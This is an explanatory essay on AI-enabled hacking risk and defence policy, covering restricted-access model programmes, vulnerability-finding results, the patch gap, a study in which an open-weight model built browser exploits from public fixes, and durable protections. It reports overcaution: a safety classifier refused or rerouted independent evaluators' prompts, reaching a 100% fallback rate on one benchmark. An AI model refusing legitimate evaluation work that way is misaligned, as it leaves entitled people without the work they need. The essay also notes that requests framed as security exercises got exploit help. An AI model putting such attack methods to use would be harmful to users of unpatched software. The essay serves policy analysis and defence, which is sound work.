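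A fixed baseline solves part of this problem. Anthropic's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons is whether a model can replace scarce expert help that a team would otherwise need. Anthropic's example of "otherwise" is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Later releases do not change that comparison, so a model can cross the threshold even if rival models already have.

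A fixed baseline shows how much the total risk has grown, but not how much a developer's own safeguard can reduce it, so a developer needs to measure both. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's regular Risk Reports are supposed to assess overall and marginal risk. If a report found high overall risk but low marginal risk, that would be evidence that the industry needed common rules, since no company could solve the problem by changing its own product.

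### What it costs to guard available abilities

Supporters of the marginal-risk approach can reply that blocking what attackers can get elsewhere mostly burdens defenders. An attacker blocked by a filter can switch to an open-weight model, but an engineer whose employer has approved only one service may not be able to. Anthropic argues that if many widely available models can find a vulnerability, it is better to let Fable find it too, so that someone can fix it. Security researchers have long held that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers.

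The classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon jailbreak blocked so broadly that it also hindered people who test models for the public. In *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, DeepLearning.AI reported that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

The reply is weaker for impulsive or unskilled attackers, who cannot easily switch to another model. An evaluator who treats every published model as equally available to everyone will underestimate what the filter prevents.

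The developer's ability to reverse its decision also matters. A company that relaxes a filter on a closed model can tighten it again the next day if it sees more misuse, but a company that publishes weights cannot recall them. An error in estimating marginal risk is therefore much more serious for an open-weight release, and the objection about small steps is stronger.

Whether to keep a filter on a closed model depends on how much legitimate work it blocks. In the example at the start, the safeguard still prevents nine attacks a year after the rival's release. If it blocks only requests to write ransomware, it hinders almost no defenders, and preventing nine attacks is reason enough to keep it. If it also keeps thousands of engineers from finding flaws in their own code, the flaws they miss could easily lead to more than nine attacks.

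## Using the lead time, and protections that outlast it

Until attackers can download a model as good as the best closed ones, defenders can use the stronger models to find and fix weaknesses first. They can also adopt protections that work even when both sides have equally good models.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when that ability is widely available.

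Toner starts from the falling cost of reaching any given level of ability. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. A government that wanted to keep a hacking skill from criminals permanently would therefore have to watch more and more people and computers. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

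She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the spread of an ability, for instance by keeping weights private, and evaluators can learn to predict dangerous abilities earlier:

buffer = warning before a closed model has the ability + lag until an open-weight model has it

With two months' warning and a lag of five months, defenders have seven months to prepare. If hospitals need nine months to replace a vulnerable system, they will be exposed for two months.

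Toner accepts that a buffer may be too short. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release. She proposes the strategy as a defense against people misusing models, not against models that escape human control.

Other writers also prefer preparation to restriction. A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and says governments should concentrate on securing computer systems. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that restrictions are brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society.

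### Who gets the stronger model first

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview. It withheld the model from general release and gave access to organisations whose software many others rely on, so that one fix would protect many users. According to Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, members included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, but not OpenAI. The programme had about 50 partners after a month, and the Cloud Security Alliance reports that it later added roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

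Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5 to the public and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for approved organisations. Anthropic also runs a Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals use its models without some of the cyber safeguards.

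OpenAI has a similar arrangement, and both companies require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. In June OpenAI made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive and more capable, and Axios reported that the model beat Mythos 5 on important tests. GPT-6 Cyber followed in the autumn.

Vetting lets a developer judge the customer instead of each request, for example by checking that the customer works for a browser maker. This protection relies on the developer's lead, so it ends when someone else publishes a comparable model.

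Z.ai used the same strategy for a much shorter time. When it announced GLM-5.3 in August, it held back the weights for two weeks and limited the most sensitive functions to selected partners and verified users. According to KrASIA, Z.ai called this scheme "trusted access".

Moonshot also delayed releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, by about two weeks. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Florian Brand tells Lambert (2026) that such delays are increasingly common and give a developer a few weeks of exclusive access to its own model. A delay can therefore have commercial as well as security benefits.

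Two weeks is enough for partners to test a model, but not for much repair work. According to Anthropic, a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average to patch. Someone also has to confirm the flaw first, and users have to install the update afterwards.

### What the programmes found and how much was fixed

In the first month, Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

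Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows progress on high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities as of 22 May.

| Stage | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by security firms or Anthropic staff | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

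Some maintainers asked to receive reports before anyone had assessed them, so the rows do not form a strict sequence. Of the assessed findings, 90.6% were real vulnerabilities and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. If the same rates applied to the rest, the scan would have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

People could not patch vulnerabilities as fast as the model found them. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to write patches. Companies that used Anthropic's tools on their own code patched faster. With Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, they patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

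Anthropic expected open-source patches to increase, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But for a flaw that Anthropic reported on 22 May, that deadline would fall on 20 August, only about a week before the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights. Much of the lead time could therefore pass before a maintainer had to act.

The security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. His *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* also rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. After five months, the security company VulnCheck checked Anthropic's published findings and reported many discrepancies, although it considers AI tools very valuable for this work. Anthropic had updated its public list only twice, in bulk, so the dates on it do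 not show when it revealed each finding. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much of the lead time produced fixes.

Anthropic has since said it will gradually move its support from finding vulnerabilities to reporting them, fixing them and getting the fixes to users.

Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel and other widely used software, and that over 1,000 of the flaws are of high or critical severity. OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox and suggested fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*. Mozilla had begun distributing updates.

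Those 81 flaws were found months after Mozilla searched Firefox with Mythos Preview. Some may have been in new code, but a stronger model can also find flaws that an earlier one missed. Defenders therefore have to repeat the search with each new generation of models.

### The patch gap

Attackers can work out a flaw from the published fix, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. The time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' computers is called the patch gap. For a user who has not yet updated, a simple estimate of the danger is:

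days exposed = days from published fix to installation − days an attacker needs to build the attack

Suppose a user installs an update ten days after the fix appears in public code. The user is safe if an expert needs a month to build an attack, but is exposed for eight days if a model can build one in two days.

Finding flaws early therefore helps only if fixes reach users before attackers can exploit the flaws. A programme that finds thousands of flaws also leads developers to publish thousands of fixes, each of which gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs. If nobody else would have found a particular flaw, publishing the fix leaves people who update slowly worse off.

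*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the Firefox experiment, in which Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 each Firefox version, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day of that version's release. According to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026), Mozilla describes its security fixes as ordinary improvements until the update ships, so the model first had to recognise which changes were security fixes. After an initial instruction to look for unreleased fixes, it worked without human help.

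GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on each of the six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Opening a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the victim's computer. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the whole Firefox project, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, cost more than $100,000, or at least $17,000 for each of the six versions. The $1,000 figure is a better estimate of what another attack would cost a group that had already done this preparation.

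To attack the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 needed a separate, undisclosed flaw as well as the published fixes. The researchers reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so similar attacks should now be harder.

About $100,000 of further attempts on Google Chrome produced no successful attack. Ament and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model refused their requests. They had described the work as a security exercise, but a criminal could describe an attack the same way.

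Keeping source code private gives only partial protection. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built 8 working attacks from 18 Firefox patches and 8 from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Ament and colleagues have not tested open-weight models on closed software, but they expect the threat to grow.

They advise developers to keep each fix private until it is ready to ship, and then to ship it quickly. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Even so, a fix made public the day after a release could go unshipped for six days, three times as long as GLM-5.3 needed.

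### The vulnerabilities of October 2026

In October 2026 defenders found two serious flaws in PHP before any known attacker did, but they lost most of the advantage within days. PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, and the two flaws became known together as PHP2Shell. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) reports that two security companies found them with leading closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. One of the companies, Calif, was taking part in OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme.

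A 2024 audit had already found one of the flaws. PHP's developers left it alone because they had more urgent problems, could not agree on a fix and did not know how anyone would exploit it. Silcock points out that models are very good at turning such a theoretical weakness into a working attack.

The developers planned to publish the patch on 22 October. After details leaked, they announced on 20 October that they would release it a day early, but attackers exploited the flaws before it came out. The PHP Foundation blamed Calif for releasing a video of the attack and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours too soon. Attackers also used the flaws against security devices reachable from the internet, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026).

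People began to call that month "Black October". During the month, GitLab, whose software many companies use to store their code, fixed a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. The flaw affected versions going back 12 years, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE Across 12 Years* (2026).

PHP2Shell is better evidence about disclosure than about open-weight models. Two careful companies had the stronger models and found the flaws first, which is how the strategy is supposed to work. But their advantage depended on many people keeping the flaws secret until the patch was ready. Silcock now treats the day a patch is announced as the last date on which users can assume that nobody is sharing a working attack.

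Some critics think the danger of PHP2Shell is exaggerated. According to Silcock, they argue that models tend to produce attacks that work only if the server is already set up unsafely.

### Whether the lead mattered

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it warned that the consequences could be severe if such abilities reached people who would not use them safely. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said it "would be an actual disaster" if criminals obtained the model itself.

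Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, disagreed in early October. By then GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold of ability, and more than a month after the release of its weights there was little public evidence of serious harm. Lambert concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open-weight in April. He thought there would have been more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk.

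In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after the October vulnerabilities, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this view but was "nervous about it". Lambert now thinks "fine" was a poor word for an expensive period in which the software industry has to change how it works, and gives more credit to safety researchers who predicted instability without exaggerating. Lambert still emphasises that an attack takes several steps. For example, someone who can exploit Firefox also has to get victims to visit the right page.

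Lambert's original argument has a weakness. GLM-5.3's weights came out almost five months after Mythos Preview, and by then Mozilla alone had fixed hundreds of flaws that an attacker with an open-weight Mythos could have looked for in April. A quiet September could therefore mean either that the danger was small or that the head start worked. One month is also a short time to detect break-ins and trace them to a particular model.

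The events of October do not prove Lambert wrong either, because researchers found the PHP flaws with closed models. Those flaws would have been just as dangerous if no developer had ever published model weights.

Anthropic argues that the lead was valuable and is now over. In September Fasano and colleagues wrote that Glasswing had given defenders a head start before malicious actors had similar models, and that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what those actors can do. The case for a head start is strongest for companies that fixed their own products quickly, and weaker for open-source software, whose maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them by late May.

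The lead may also have been smaller than Anthropic suggests. Axios reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and that the security company Aisle claimed to outperform it on several tests.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy. A model that criminals can run privately could help them at every stage of an attack, even if it is not the best at any of them. If he is right, a programme that looks for unknown software flaws addresses only part of the threat.

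### Defenders outside the restricted programmes

A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a software library may never get into a vetted programme. Goldstein expected Glasswing to reach only a tiny share of the world's vulnerable infrastructure at first, and expected the United States to protect its own interests before those of other countries. All of these defenders can use an open-weight model without anyone's approval, and can run it on confidential data without sending the data to another company.

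Z.ai made this argument when it released GLM-5.3, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Axios pointed to Hugging Face, which had used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in at the company. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* calls this overstated.

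Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. But attackers can use a new model as soon as they download it, while defenders have to write a fix, test it and install it everywhere. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks told Goldstein that power plants and water systems have often gone years without updates, because a change to one part can cause failures in others. Operators could use an open-weight model to find flaws in these systems, but the flaws would be just as hard to fix.

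Restricted programmes and open-weight models help different defenders. A few hundred large organisations can fix widely used software for everyone else, but they can't check the code a hospital wrote for itself. The hospital needs a model it can get, and a somewhat weaker one may be good enough to find common mistakes.

### Installed patches

A patch passes the parity test once users have installed it, because an attacker with an equally good model cannot exploit a flaw that is no longer there. The protection relies on the defender's position, since the owner of a computer decides what software it runs.

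The patch has to cover every affected component. Alpine Linux, a volunteer project, upgraded its GitLab server, but the flaw was also in Ruby, the programming language GitLab runs on. The project discovered this after someone tried to break in, and then rebuilt the server (The Hacker News, *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw*, 2026). Defenders also have little time to patch. Attackers began exploiting a different GitLab flaw one day after its disclosure (Arghire, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*, 2026).

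A patch also does nothing about flaws that nobody has found. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each search with a certain model has a 50% chance of finding any one of them. If the searches are independent and the defender fixes everything found, an average of about three flaws remain after five searches. If exactly three remain, an attacker who searches once with the same model has almost a 90% chance of finding at least one. After ten searches by the defender, an average of 0.1 flaws remain, and the attacker's chance is about 5%. When both sides have equally capable models, a defender can therefore leave the attacker little to find by searching much more, until a better model can find other flaws.

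Anthropic recommends measures that do not depend on any single patch arriving in time, such as secure default settings and complete logs.

### Formally verified code

Ordinary testing tries a program on a limited number of inputs. Goldstein mentions a flaw that Mythos Preview found in a line of code that had passed five million tests. Formal verification replaces the tests with a computer-checked mathematical proof that the program meets its specification for every possible input. For example, a team could prove that nobody can read a server's files without first passing the login check.

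This protection needs no secret, so the attacker can read both the code and the proof. However capable the attacker's model is, it cannot find an input that breaks a property the team has correctly proved. As with a patch, the defender only needs to control which code the computer runs.

But the proof covers only what the specification includes. A program that lets in an intruder with a stolen password is still behaving exactly as specified. The proof also assumes that the hardware and any unverified software around the program work correctly. A capable attacker would look for weaknesses there.

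Verification has remained rare because it takes so much work. In 2009 an Australian team completed a proof for seL4, a small operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took roughly 20 person-years, including work on the necessary tools, and a modern browser has tens of millions of lines. Models that write proofs could greatly reduce this work, but most software has no precise specification to verify it against, and people would still have to decide what to specify.

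### Signed provenance records

A camera or a news organisation can digitally sign a photograph with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes the picture, the signature no longer matches. An attacker's model may produce a perfectly convincing fake, but it can't produce a valid signature without the private key, so the protection depends on keeping that key secret.

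Unlike a good watermark, a signature is easy to remove, because an attacker can save the picture without it. Signatures therefore help honest people prove where a picture came from, but they do not identify fakes. They protect viewers only if viewers are suspicious of unsigned pictures, but most genuine pictures online are unsigned.

A signature also does not show that a picture is truthful. Someone could use a signing camera to photograph a fake on a screen, or steal the key. The software that checks signatures can have flaws too. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity. The mathematics behind the certificates was sound, and the developers have since patched the code.

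### Identity checks

An identity check on an AI service, like a ban, does not stop an attacker from using another model. Checks at the target of an attack, such as a bank or a company network, still work when attackers' models are as capable as defenders' models, provided the checks require something that a model cannot generate.

At one of Glasswing's partner banks, a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to arrange a $1.5 million transfer. Mythos Preview helped the bank detect the fraud. A bank could also require approval from a security key that the customer keeps at home, so that even a convincing phone call would not be enough to authorize a transfer. This protection relies on a physical object that holds a secret and on the bank's control over the account. Multi-factor authentication, which Anthropic also recommends, works similarly when the second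 factor is a device.

Checks that rely on how a person or document looks or sounds do not outlast the defender's lead. If a bank verifies customers by voice or by a photograph of a passport, its software has to recognise fakes made by ever better models, so the check itself depends on a capability gap.

Even a strong check fails if an attacker can bypass it. The PHP flaws let intruders take over security devices without logging in, so a physical key would not have stopped them. Strong checks also exclude honest people who lose their device or have no documents.

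### Screening of DNA synthesis orders

A model might one day design a dangerous virus, but someone would still have to make it. Many laboratories order DNA from specialised companies, which can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Toner cites the screening rules in President Biden's executive order on AI as an example of using an adaptation buffer. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

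Screening relies on a physical bottleneck, because the attacker needs a material product that a supplier can refuse to make. An attacker with a better model still has to get the order past that supplier.

However, part of the screening depends on a capability gap. If a model can redesign a harmful sequence so it no longer resembles the original, the company's software has to recognise what the new sequence does. The check on the customer does not depend on this gap, although a criminal could work for a respectable laboratory or steal an employee's identity.

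Coverage matters most, because if 19 out of 20 suppliers screen their orders, an attacker can look for the twentieth. Laboratories can also buy machines that make short pieces of DNA, so the makers of those machines would have to build in similar checks. Governments have more control over DNA supply than over model weights, since they can inspect factories and shipments, but only if they require screening from every supplier they can reach.
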